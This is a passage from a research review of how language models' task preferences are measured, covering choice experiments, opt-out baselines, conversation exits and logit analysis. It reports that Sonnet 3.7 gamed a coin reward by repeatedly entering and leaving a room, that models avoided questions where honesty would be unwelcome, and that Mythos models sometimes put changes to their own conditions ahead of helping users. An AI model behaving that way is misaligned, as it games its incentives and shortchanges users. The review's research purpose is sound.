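where σ is the logistic function, T is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter option, and a and b are fitted to its choices. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths typical for that model, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. Suppose the averages are 80% for tedious tasks and 55% for creative ones. The gap is 0.25. A model that only wanted to write less would choose the shorter version equally often in both groups, and its gap would be about zero.

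Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The design is good because the two options differ only in quantity, so the model cannot be choosing by topic or style. But the gap measures a difference between two groups of tasks, and either group can produce it. In the models that always reason, part of the gap's growth came from more capable models choosing *longer* creative tasks. This preference for writing metaphors would widen the gap even if the model were indifferent to sorting.

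The two groups differ in the risk of error as well as in tedium. Conversions, sorting and Roman numerals have right answers, and the prompt forbids the model to show any working. Every extra item is another chance to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can't be marked wrong in the same way. A model trained to be accurate might choose 80 conversions over 160 for that reason alone. One of Wang and colleagues' main conclusions is that tedium aversion is "emergent", since training rewards models for doing dull work. But if the models are avoiding errors, training explains the result quite well. Adding a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help separate the two explanations, as would adding puzzles that have right answers but aren't dull.

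### Leisure questions and unwelcome truths

For the second experiment, a person selected 20 real questions from the website Quora in each of nine categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. A tenth category, "leisure", came from the models' own writing. Wang and colleagues asked each model to write about anything it wanted, and another model labelled 84% of the resulting 400 essays "contemplative". Llama 3.3 70B then wrote Quora-style questions that such essays would naturally answer. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. Wang and colleagues paired each question only with the same-numbered question in each of the other categories. This gave 20 question pairs for each of the 45 pairs of categories, or 900 in total.

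The leisure questions had the highest Elo rating for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models avoided requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments.

The leisure result may partly reflect who wrote the questions. Of the 514 questions in the published data, the 20 leisure questions are the only ones that a model wrote. Llama wrote them under instructions to imitate the messy style of real users, but the models may still have favoured something in machine-written text. Testing machine-written questions on other topics, such as faulty printers, would settle this. Even if the result holds, calling it "leisure" goes beyond what the experiment shows, which is that a model's free writing predicts which question it picks from a menu. That link between two kinds of behaviour needs no assumption about rest or enjoyment.

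Wang and colleagues then looked for features that could explain the choices. Each of the 20 models labelled the questions on 15 features, and they used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. The table gives the pooled effects and what each implies for a choice between two otherwise identical questions.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
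|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

They call the third effect, which appeared in all 20 models, "covert sycophancy". They argue that training has taught models to stop flattering users openly, and that models now avoid questions where honesty would hurt. This interpretation goes further than the evidence, because no user in the experiment went without an answer they needed. The model always had another question to answer, and the study does not report that models were dishonest when they did choose a question where honesty would hurt. Such questions may also be more personal or harder to answer well in ways that the other 14 features don't capture. A better test would keep the question the same and vary only the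 true answer, for instance by asking whether an essay is good and attaching either a good essay or a bad one.

The labels are a further difficulty. The 20 models' agreement on the "unwelcome truth" label had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The main results use each model's own labels to explain its choices. When Wang and colleagues used the majority label instead, the effects pointed the same way, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.64 and differed most for obscenity and unwelcome truths. They argue that this strengthens their case, since a model avoids the questions that it considers awkward itself. But whatever makes a model avoid a question could equally make it label the question awkward, so the majority labels are the safer basis for a claim about the questions.

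### Occupational tasks and agreement between models

The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments. Wang and colleagues took 20 tasks from each of nine sectors and matched them in the same way, making 720 pairs. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance.

Nobody knows whether the models would have finished the work they chose, because their responses were cut off at 300 tokens. The prompt is a bigger problem because it describes the choice as a preference to be recorded before the task is assigned, but then tells the model to begin work at once. It also says that some tasks have reference files, which the model would receive "at the time of completion". A model that has to start immediately has a practical reason to avoid a task whose files are missing. If real estate tasks depend on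 such files more often than scientific ones, this could explain some of the aversion to real estate.

The models agreed strongly in how they ranked questions. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was 0.79 across the ten question categories and 0.63 across individual questions. Agreement was lower for occupational work, at 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for tasks, and some pairs of models showed almost none. The overall agreement makes it unlikely that the rankings are noise, but it doesn't show that the models share underlying preferences, because a badly worded question or a missing file could lead all of them to avoid the same item.

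### Capability and coherence

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences. On the Quora questions, capability correlated at −0.67 with the rate of cycles and at 0.51 with preference strength, which is how far a model's choice probabilities are from 50%. For occupational tasks, capability correlated at 0.55 with preference strength.

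Position bias weakens the results on cycles. A model that usually picks whatever comes first will often produce a cycle when the order is random, even if its views about the tasks are consistent. When Wang and colleagues left out models with a bias of 200 Elo points or more, the correlation on Quora questions weakened only to −0.60, although a rank-based version was no longer significant. On occupational tasks it shrank to −0.25 (p = 0.42), which is little evidence of any trend. They still prefer the unfiltered figures because, they argue, a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. Although those figures are reasonable for measuring how reliably a model chooses, the filtered figures, or preference strength, which already corrects for position, are better for judging whether its preferences *about tasks* become more coherent.

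Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Wang and colleagues reply that the models have to do the work either way, and that most of these choices have no obvious "right" answer. The second point is convincing for a choice between manufacturing and health care, but much less so for obscene or harmful questions, because a model that suspects a test can easily guess which option its developers would want it to avoid.

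### Stable choices without statements to compare

None of the three experiments measures stated preferences separately from the tasks. On the Quora menus, the model is asked "Which question do you prefer to answer?", writes the letter of an option and then answers that question, so the letter is both its stated preference and its choice. The free-writing sessions offered no menu. The study therefore shows that models make stable choices between tasks they then have to do, but it does not test whether their stated preferences predict those choices.

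Researchers could easily add the missing condition by asking about the same pairs in fresh conversations, without the instruction to do the task. High agreement would be hard to interpret, though, because the two prompts would be nearly identical. Hung found almost perfect agreement between two such similar formats and none between less similar ones. A stated measure in a different format, such as a rating of each task on its own, would be a harder test.

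Nahum and colleagues ran a test of this kind on five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one set of sessions, the models rated how motivated they were to do each task, from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they were given 1,500 random pairs of tasks, chose one task from each pair, and were told to do the one they picked. All five tended to choose the task they had rated higher. The fitted slopes imply that when two ratings differ by ten points, GPT-4o mini picks the higher-rated task 78% of the time and GPT-4o 75%, but Llama 3.1 8B only 55%.

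So these ratings do predict choices, though weakly for some models. On average, the chosen task had the higher rating in 57.6% of pairs. Ties may lower this figure, since GPT-4o mini has the steepest slope but the lowest share, 49.2%. The mix of tasks probably raises it. The 1,305 tasks include 169 that require physical action and 70 that a model ought to refuse. If those groups don't overlap, about a third of random pairs contain at least one such task, which a model could rate low and reject because it can't or shouldn't do it. The slope for pairs without these tasks would be more informative. Nahum and colleagues also stopped each reply just before the work began, so, as with the occupational tasks, the models expected to do work that they never finished.

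### Letters in four rooms

In an early study from July 2025, Tagliabue and Dung compared what three models said with what they did over a longer series of choices. The models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old. Tagliabue and Dung first asked each model what it would like to talk about, wording the question three ways and collecting 100 replies to each wording. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its answers over AI, creativity and language.

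The model then entered the four rooms, each containing 20 letters from imaginary users. One room had letters on its favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks and one had hostile criticism. After a tour with previews, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait, and it replied to each letter it read. Tagliabue and Dung ran ten sessions per model in each of three conditions. In the first, movement was free. In the second, the model received 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the favourite room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room, including 2 for the favourite room and 20 for criticism.

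| Share of letters read in the favourite room | Free | With costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

With four rooms, a model without preferences would read about 25% of its letters in each. In the free condition, the stated preferences of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly predicted their choices, while those of Sonnet 3.7 seemed not to. Tagliabue and Dung describe "reliable correlations" between stated preferences and behaviour, but they give no correlation coefficient for this experiment. A coefficient would hardly be meaningful, because the models had named favourite topics without ranking the other three kinds of letter. The test can show only whether the favourite came first.

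The first room each model chose provides a little more evidence. It is comparable across all 30 of a model's sessions, because the models heard about the coins only after reading four letters. The session records show that Opus 4 started in its favourite room 23 times, Sonnet 4 26 times and Sonnet 3.7 16 times, where chance would give about 7 or 8. Even Sonnet 3.7 may therefore have had a preference that does not show in its shares of letters. Results from only ten sessions are noisy, however. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in 90%, 80% and 60% of sessions in the three conditions, although the conditions did not yet differ at that point.

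The costs and rewards are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven visits to the favourite room towards zero, so a share of 25% or more reveals a strong preference. But the fee applied to entering a room, and a model could pay once and read all 20 letters. The budget also forced few choices. Opus 4 finished every session with a recorded balance of at least 128 of its 200 coins. The models had little reason to save coins, which bought nothing except entry.

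The rewards had the opposite fault, since a model could collect them without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the criticism room, earning 1,150 coins on average. Opus 4 did this in a few sessions, but in another it wrote that it should resist the temptation and stayed in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung take such differences as a sign that the letters still mattered to some models. But the models may simply have differed in how readily they pursue any score. A better design would award coins for each letter read and give the model something to spend them on.

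In a separate experiment, Tagliabue and Dung tested how small changes to the prompt affect models' answers to a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. Three of the four models were the same as in the experiment where models chose rooms. Asking Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204, and having Sonnet 3.7 read an unrelated dialogue first raised its average from 210 to 253. Some changes had no clear effect, such as asking Sonnet 4 to end its sentences with mathematical symbols. Answers were consistent within each version of the prompt.

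These figures concern statements about wellbeing, but pilot runs with Sonnet 3.7 suggest that room choices may be equally fragile. When the prompt reported how many of a room's 20 letters the model had read, the model finished every letter in the room before moving on. When the prompt mentioned that the building held 80 letters, the model set out to read all 80.

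## Offering a way out or a swap

A model that always picks the word list over the temperature conversions may still prefer to do neither. A forced choice can't show this, because every answer counts in favour of one task or the other. The fitted utilities can't show it either, because they measure only differences between tasks. A model willing to do all its tasks can have the same utilities as one that would decline them all if it could.

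### Fixing the zero point

Adding an opt-out to the menus solves this problem. The researcher sets the opt-out's utility to zero and fits the task utilities relative to it. The Bradley–Terry probability of choosing task x over opting out is then σ(u(x)), where σ is the logistic function. The model therefore takes on a task more often than not if its utility is positive, and usually declines if it is negative.

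In the earlier example, the story's utility was 2.2 higher than the list's, and the list's was 0.85 higher than the conversions'. Suppose the model also picks the list over opting out in 12 of 20 answers. Relative to opting out, the list then has a utility of ln(12/8), or 0.41, which puts the story at 2.60 and the conversions at −0.44. These utilities predict that the model will take on the story 93% of the time and the conversions 39% of the time. If it had picked the list only once in 20 answers, the ranking would be the same, but all three utilities would be negative, and the model would be predicted to take on even the story only 32% of the time.

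### Task choices in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used an opt-out baseline in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested its new model. It gave Opus 4 pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact, and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some of the options were ways out, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". Anthropic converted the choices into Elo ratings over 75 rounds and set the average rating of the opt-outs as zero.

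Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below this baseline, compared with 7.9% of the positive-impact tasks. About 90% of the positive and ambiguous tasks were above it, and Anthropic concludes that most real use is in line with Opus 4's preferences. Opus 4 also had a weak preference for easier tasks and no consistent preference between topics.

That conclusion depends on how the model treats the baseline. Training rewards an assistant for answering requests, so it may rank almost any harmless request above doing nothing. If so, a rating above zero shows only that the model takes on the task when it could decline. Averaging the opt-outs may well also hide a difference between them, since doing nothing leaves the conversation open and discontinuing ends it.

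Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger test with 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real use. The model chose between pairs of tasks over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs options with similar records. It tended to choose difficult tasks and avoid harmful ones. In one example, it chose to design an art installation about an animal's senses rather than a low-cost water filter, though Opus 4 had rated both tasks among its highest. Because the test had no opt-out, it can't show whether Mythos Preview would rather do nothing than design the filter or just liked the installation more.

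Two system cards from June 2026 add a more controlled method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes families of tasks that differ in one respect, such as difficulty or harm, and compares every task with the same reference tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same method. Sonnet 5 was most likely to choose tasks of medium difficulty, while for Mythos 5 the likelihood dropped only at the hardest level. An insulting tone made Mythos 5 less likely to choose a task but did not have this effect on Sonnet 5.

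Every variant is compared with the same reference tasks, but those tasks are also work. The method can therefore show that harm makes the model less likely to choose a task, but not at what point the model would decline. This limitation matters because Anthropic presents the Sonnet 5 results as a help in predicting how satisfied copies of Claude will be with their work.

| Model | Instruction about the chosen task | Opt-out baseline |
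|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Complete it | Average of the opt-outs |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Complete it | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Not stated | None reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Not stated | None reported |

Even for the first two models, Anthropic does not say whether it let them finish the work or how it counted replies that refused both tasks.

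The Mythos Preview card also comes close to comparing stated preferences with consequential choices. Anthropic repeated the test with other prompts, including a casual version that didn't ask the model to do the task it chose. The rankings from different prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except for the ranking from a prompt that asked which task was most helpful. Removing the work therefore changed the ranking only moderately. But the casual version also changed the wording, so the effect of removing the work alone is unknown. The ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by preference, which suggests that the model was not simply picking whatever it judged most useful.

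### Two other studies with an opt-out at zero

The small study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned earlier was a partial replication of the Opus 4 test. It used the ten tasks that Anthropic had published as examples of Opus 4's highest and lowest ratings, added "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like", and fitted Bradley–Terry utilities with "Do nothing" at zero. In both reply formats, the two models agreed on which tasks were above and below zero. Such agreement was fairly easy to reach because the tasks came from the two ends of Opus 4's ranking. The size of the utilities differed substantially between models and between reply formats. The models only had to say which task they wanted to work on, so their answers had no consequences.

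In the replication, Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated two-task sequences of those same tasks below doing nothing. A zero point measured on single tasks may therefore not hold for longer jobs.

*Social Priors* trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents, which described AI users as mostly helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own goals or just getting tasks done. Each copy then chose between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody, with the utility of opting out fixed at zero. Training on any of the four sets lowered the utility of every kind of task, even when the documents described users as helpful. The opt-out revealed this drop, which a ranking of the tasks would have missed because an equal drop in every utility leaves the order unchanged.

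Noisier choices pull all utilities towards zero, which could explain part of the drop but not all of it. The original model's utility for helping the user was 1.57 higher than for helping a third party, 2.82 higher than for benefiting itself and 2.94 higher than for benefiting nobody. For the model trained on exploitative users, these gaps were 0.15, 0.90 and 1.40, or 10%, 32% and 48% of their original size. Noise alone would have shrunk all three by about the same factor.

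The researchers used Wang and colleagues' prompt but read the choice from the probabilities of the first token, "A" or "B", so they finished measuring before any work began.

### Doing nothing or doing something else

"Do nothing" is the simplest opt-out, but it also requires the least output, so a model might choose it only to avoid a long reply. To check, researchers can replace the opt-out with a trivial task, such as replying with a single word. If the model chooses the trivial task over the original one as often as it chose to do nothing, it was probably avoiding length.

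Training to be helpful pushes the other way, toward doing the work. A prompt can reduce this pressure by stating that nobody needs the work and that either choice is fine. Comparing results with and without that statement shows how far the zero point moves. A utility that changes sign between the two versions is too close to zero to interpret.

"Do anything you like" is a different kind of offer, because the model replaces the assigned task with one it chooses. Opus 4 preferred such offers to many ordinary tasks. Free choice is therefore best treated as another task to compare. If researchers used it as the zero point for utility, many tasks would get negative utilities even though the model would readily do them when the alternative was to do nothing.

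### Why refusals are a poor measure

A model can also opt out by refusing, even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. But developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a drug may just be following that training. Refusals are also weak evidence of preferences among harmless tasks, since a model may strongly prefer writing stories to sorting lists and still never refuse to sort a list. Refusals are more informative when the request stays the same and only an irrelevant detail changes, such as who would receive a donation.

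*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested whether leaving a conversation, or "bailing", is different from refusing. One experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In two Qwen models, refusals fell as expected, but the models tended to leave more often. With a jailbreak, a model left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0–2% without one.

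This suggests that refusing and leaving have partly different causes. But jailbreaks are strange and often hostile, and Ensign and colleagues list them among the things that make models leave. The models may have been reacting to the jailbreak rather than to the request that followed it.

A second experiment avoids that problem by changing the model instead of the prompt. The researchers used versions of Qwen3-8B that had been edited to remove the internal direction that drives refusals. The rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but only with some ways of offering the exit. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it wanted to leave, two of the three edited versions left less often than the original.

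The figures for leaving without refusing also involve an approximation. When a model leaves at once, there is no answer to classify as a refusal or a reply. Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals in separate runs without an exit, and multiplied the two probabilities for each prompt:

P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(leaves) × P(does not refuse).

The formula assumes that, for a given prompt, leaving and refusing are independent. Suppose a model both refuses and leaves in half its replies to a prompt, and does neither in the other half. The true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but the formula gives 25%. The formula is much more accurate when a model nearly always leaves and almost never refuses. Across many models, refusal rates did not appear to predict how often a model left, but the statistical tests were inconclusive.

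### Leaving the conversation

Ensign and colleagues let models leave a conversation in three ways: by calling a tool that ends it, writing an agreed phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to leave. They ran three open-weight models through records of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with the model replying to every user message. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the type of exit.

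These rates are probably too high. The records contained another model's replies, which could raise the rate up to fourfold for reasons the researchers can't fully explain. The inserted question also produced false positives, which they estimate at 22%. Allowing for both, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations. The recorded conversations were already complete, so calling the tool didn't end any of them, but a model calling it had every reason to expect that it would.

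The type of exit affected both how often a model left and which prompts it left. Moving the inserted question into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, produced another pattern. Ensign and colleagues point out that human preferences also change with the wording of a question, and they don't treat this sensitivity as a reason to dismiss the models' preferences. But different exits set different zero points for measuring utility, so a utility measured relative to "Do nothing" can't replace one measured relative to a tool that ends the conversation.

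Models also leave conversations for reasons other than dislike. Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left. They found the expected harmful requests and abusive users, but also cases in which a user had correctly pointed out a mistake and the model left because it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Leaving for that reason looks more like a judgment about its own ability than a preference about the conversation.

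In Anthropic's test of Opus 4, the model could actually end a conversation at any time, although the users were simulated. Another Claude model played 850 different users in 18 categories. Anthropic then counted how many conversations in each category ended before the seventh turn. Opus 4 most often left conversations involving harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often left those about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts.

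Anthropic treats this agreement with the task ratings as further evidence of genuine preferences. But safety training could explain the agreement, because both tests mainly separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. A more informative comparison would use only harmless conversations and test, for example, whether the model leaves repetitive ones sooner than varied ones.

An early exit doesn't always indicate aversion. When two copies of Opus 4 talked to each other with no set task, their conversations were warm and enthusiastic. Yet when they had the option to end these conversations, they did so after about seven turns, usually by bringing them to a natural close. Researchers therefore need to read the last few messages as well as count the turns.

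Exits in real products are even harder to interpret because developers decide when models may use them. Anthropic describes letting models leave potentially distressing conversations as a low-cost precaution in case they have welfare. But Opus 4's instructions told it to leave only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone might be at risk of self-harm. How often it leaves therefore reflects these rules more than its preferences.

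If a model never takes an option to decline, that may tell researchers little. During the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic interviewed three saved versions of the model 30 times in total and offered each the option of declining. None did, but with only 30 interviews, the true rate of declining could still be as high as about 10%. One version objected that "a consent process where only 'yes' has causal power isn't a consent process". The same objection applies to tests of preference, where opting out has to change what happens next and the model needs some reason to believe that it will.

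### Trading helpfulness for better conditions

Anthropic has also tested how much models value changes to their own circumstances, including the ability to leave. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether it would prefer a change it had suggested in interviews or a situation in which it was helpful or avoided harm. The model chose the change over minor help, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time. When the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as an insulting message, it chose the change only 12% of the time.

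Both figures come from hypothetical choices, since the answers changed nothing. They also depend on the prompt, which began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The 83% fell to 59% without that introduction, and it appears to have risen to 91% with a note saying that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. One sentence in the card swaps the 83% and 91% figures, but that contradicts the main result and the order of the figures for the other models.

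Across five models, the ability to end interactions was the least popular change, chosen over minor help only 23% of the time. This is compatible with the finding that models leave some conversations when they can. In the exit tests, the model could leave without giving anything up, whereas here it had to forgo helping someone for an option it might never use.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic made the trade-offs more detailed. Some changes applied only to the copy of the model answering the question, and others to all copies. In 4% of cases, Mythos 5 chose a change for its own copy over sparing one person a ruined day. In 21%, it chose a change for all copies over preventing thousands of ruined days a year. When the alternatives were the largest gains in helpfulness, it chose the change in 9% of cases for its own copy and 24% for all copies.

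The model's explanations make these choices hard to interpret as self-interest. In 73% of the replies in which Mythos 5 chose a change, it argued that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic removed these replies, the rate for having a say in its own deployment fell from 74% to 7%, and the rate for knowing basic facts about itself fell from 67% to zero. This filter may also have removed replies in which the model had several reasons, so the filtered rates are not clean measures of self-interest. But they do show that the model did not describe many of the apparent trade-offs as trade-offs.

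Sonnet 5 used this argument much less, and Anthropic found that removing such replies left the model's ranking of the changes largely the same. Sonnet 5 was also among the models most willing to give up helpfulness, but again, no change depended on its answers.

### Testing preferences with swap offers

In a swap offer, the researcher assigns the model one of two tasks at random and offers the other before the model starts. The model replies "keep" or "swap" and then has to do the task it chose. This is closer to ordinary use, in which someone else usually assigns the work. Because both outcomes involve work, the pull of a short reply and the model's training to be helpful bias its answer less than they do with an opt-out.

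No published study appears to have tested models' own task preferences in this way, so this section borrows its design from economics. Jack Knetsch (1989) gave some people a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each group the other item. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had. A third group, which could choose freely, split fairly evenly between the two. The swap offers alone would have suggested that the first two groups had strong and opposite preferences.

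The analysis therefore has to separate preference from attachment to the assigned task. Let d be the difference in utility between the preferred task and the other one, and let s be the extra utility a task gains from being the one assigned. The chances of accepting are then

σ(d − s) when the offer is the preferred task, and

σ(−d − s) when the offer is the less preferred task.

Suppose a model accepts the story 50% of the time when assigned the list, and accepts the list 10% of the time when assigned the story. Then d − s = 0 and −d − s = ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, so d = s = 1.10. In a neutral choice, with neither task already assigned, the model should pick the story σ(1.10), or 75%, of the time. A researcher who offered only the story would see 50% acceptance and might conclude that the model was indifferent.

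In Knetsch's experiment, about 10% of participants accepted the swap in each direction, which gives d = 0 and s = 2.2. With d = 0, a neutral choice should split evenly, and the third group's choices were close to that.

With language models, s could well be negative. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked a small Qwen3 model to state buying and selling prices for the same objects. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. The model did the reverse, and other models that reason before answering showed similar trends. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to offer fair prices instead of seeking an advantage. These stated prices for imaginary objects are weak evidence about tasks, but they give reason not to assume that models behave like Knetsch's participants.

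A helpful model might also read an offer as a hint that the user wants it to swap. If it accepts a swap to its preferred task 90% of the time and to the less preferred one 70% of the time, then d = 0.67 and s = −1.52. It would pick the preferred task only 66% of the time in a neutral choice, so looking only at the 90% would greatly exaggerate its preference.

The two acceptance rates are just enough to calculate d and s, so they can't test the assumption that attachment is equally strong for both tasks. Researchers can test it with a third group of trials that presents a neutral choice. In the story example, a result far from 75% would mean that the assumption is wrong or that the offer changes the choice in some other way. Researchers can also offer a swap between two equivalent tasks, such as two lists of the same length. In that case d should be zero, so with s = 1.10 the model should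 accept about 25% of the time.

The precision of the estimates also depends on the number of trials. With 100 offers in each direction, the 95% interval for d in the story example runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which means picking the story between 67% and 81% of the time. If the model accepts every offer or none, the estimates become infinite, as they do with one-sided answers in a Bradley–Terry fit.

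Researchers should separately analyse offers made after the model has started. A model that has sorted half the list has less work left, and the text it has written makes continuing more likely. Both would add to s, even if the model had no attachment to the list when it began.

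## Analysing menu choices with a conditional logit

Researchers can use a conditional logit to test whether the stated utilities predict the choices collected from many menus. It extends the pairwise Bradley–Terry formula to menus of any size. Economists have used it since McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Below, "the logit" means the statistical model, and "the model" still means the language model.

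### From random utility to choice probabilities

On any one trial, option i has the utility U_i = V_i + ε_i. V_i is the part that the researcher can explain from the option's attributes, and ε_i is a random part that covers everything else. The model takes the option with the highest total. For a task with stated utility u,

V = α + βu,

and for the opt-out, V = 0. The researcher measures u beforehand, in separate questions. The constant α is the general pull of taking on any task, and β shows how strongly the stated utility predicts the choice. β is the quantity of interest. If it is zero, the stated ranking gives no help in predicting which task the model takes.

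The logit assumes that the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). One justification, given in lecture slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, is that the largest of many small random influences approximately follows this distribution. The assumption also leads to a simple formula.

Suppose that ε_i takes the value x. Option i then beats option j if ε_j is below V_i − V_j + x. Because the random parts are independent, the chance of beating every rival is the product of the separate chances:

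∏ exp(−e^−x · e^(V_j − V_i)), over all j other than i.

To average over the possible values of x, multiply this product by the density of x, which is e^−x · exp(−e^−x), and integrate. Substituting t = e^−x turns the integral into

P(i) = ∫ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, from t = 0 to infinity,

where K is the sum of e^(V_j − V_i) over the whole menu, including i itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e^(V_i) gives the conditional logit:

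P(i) = e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j).

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and researchers fit α and β in the same way as Bradley–Terry utilities.

### A worked menu

For example, a menu might offer a short story with a stated utility of 1.0, a word list at −0.5, and an opt-out. If α = 0 and β = 1, the three exponentials are 2.72, 0.61 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 4.32, gives the first row below.

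| | Story | List | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | 62.9% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| α = 0, β = 0.2 | 39.1% | 28.9% | 32.0% |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

When β falls to 0.2, the story is only 1.35 times as popular as the list, although the model's stated utilities are the same as before. Raising α to 2 makes opting out rare but leaves the ratio between the two tasks at 4.48. The reason is that e^α multiplies both tasks equally and cancels:

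e^(α + 1.0) / e^(α − 0.5) = e^1.5 = 4.48.

A model trained to be helpful may therefore almost never opt out and still show clear preferences between tasks.

In this single menu, the ratio of choices between the two tasks determines β, and the opt-out rate then determines α, so only trials in which the model takes a task provide information about β. With the values in the first row, 100 independent trials would give a 95% interval for β of about 0.6 to 1.4. Many menus add information, because a model that acts on its stated preferences should opt out more often when both tasks have low utility. Fitting β again to only the trials in which the model took a task is a useful check. If this β is much larger than the β from all trials, the stated preferences may predict which task the model picks but not whether it works at all.

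Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral replies before ranking values. If the logit is correct, dropping the opt-outs from the worked menu in the same way would leave the ratio at 4.48. But we could no longer estimate α or tell whether the model avoids particular menus.

### What the size of β means

Adding 1 to every stated utility would leave β unchanged and lower α by β, so researchers should set the zero at a meaningful point, such as the average task, before interpreting α. The size of β depends on the units of u. On the logistic scale, β = 1 means that the model's choices separate the tasks as sharply as its stated answers did, a result that would appear as β = 0.0058 if u were in Elo points.

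Comparing β between language models is riskier, because the data can't show how large the random parts are. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that choices identify only the product of a coefficient and a scale parameter, which is larger when there is less noise. Researchers usually set the scale to 1, so any difference in noise ends up in the coefficients. If two models give the same weight to their stated preferences but the second chooses with twice as much noise, its β will be 0.5 instead of 1, and its ratio of stories to lists will be 2.1 instead of 4.5. Raising the sampling temperature can have the same effect.

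Noise in the stated answers, by contrast, makes β larger. A model that answers erratically gets stated utilities that lie close together, so fitting the same choices takes a larger β. Sampling error in the stated utilities u separately pulls β towards zero, and asking each stated-preference question more times reduces this error.

The ratio of two coefficients from the same fit avoids the problem of choice noise because the scale cancels. Suppose β is 1 and every 100 extra tokens of output lower V by 0.25. One unit of stated utility then offsets 400 extra tokens. A model with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.125 makes the same trade-off with more noise. However, the ratio becomes very large and erratic when its denominator is close to zero.

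### Position, length and harmfulness

The logit also needs terms for position. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* points out that when the options in a menu have no lasting labels, "Brand 1" is only Brand 1 because it comes first in the list. A separate constant for "option A" therefore measures the effect of being first. Menus of tasks need one α shared by all tasks, plus a term for each position.

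Suppose that, in the first row of the worked menu, coming first adds 1 to an option's V. With the story first, the model picks the story 82.1% of the time and the list 6.7%. With the list first, the shares are 50.6% and 30.7%. The ratio of story to list choices is 12.2 in the first order and 1.65 in the second. Averaging the percentages gives a ratio of about 3.5, which understates the preference. Averaging the natural logarithms of the two ratios gives 1.5, the correct difference in V, and a position term in the logit makes the same correction. The opt-out's position has to vary too, because if it always comes last, α will include any dislike the model has of the last position.

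Length and harmfulness can enter V in the same way as u, each with its own coefficient. If a model says it dislikes harmful tasks and then avoids them, its stated preferences have predicted its choices. But when V includes harmfulness, that coefficient captures much of the effect and β shrinks. Researchers should therefore report β with and without these features. The estimate without them measures how well stated utility predicts choices, while the estimate with them measures what stated utility adds to the observable features of the tasks. When almost every low-ranked task is harmful, the data can't separate the effect of stated utility from that of harmfulness.

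### Repeated answers and held-out menus

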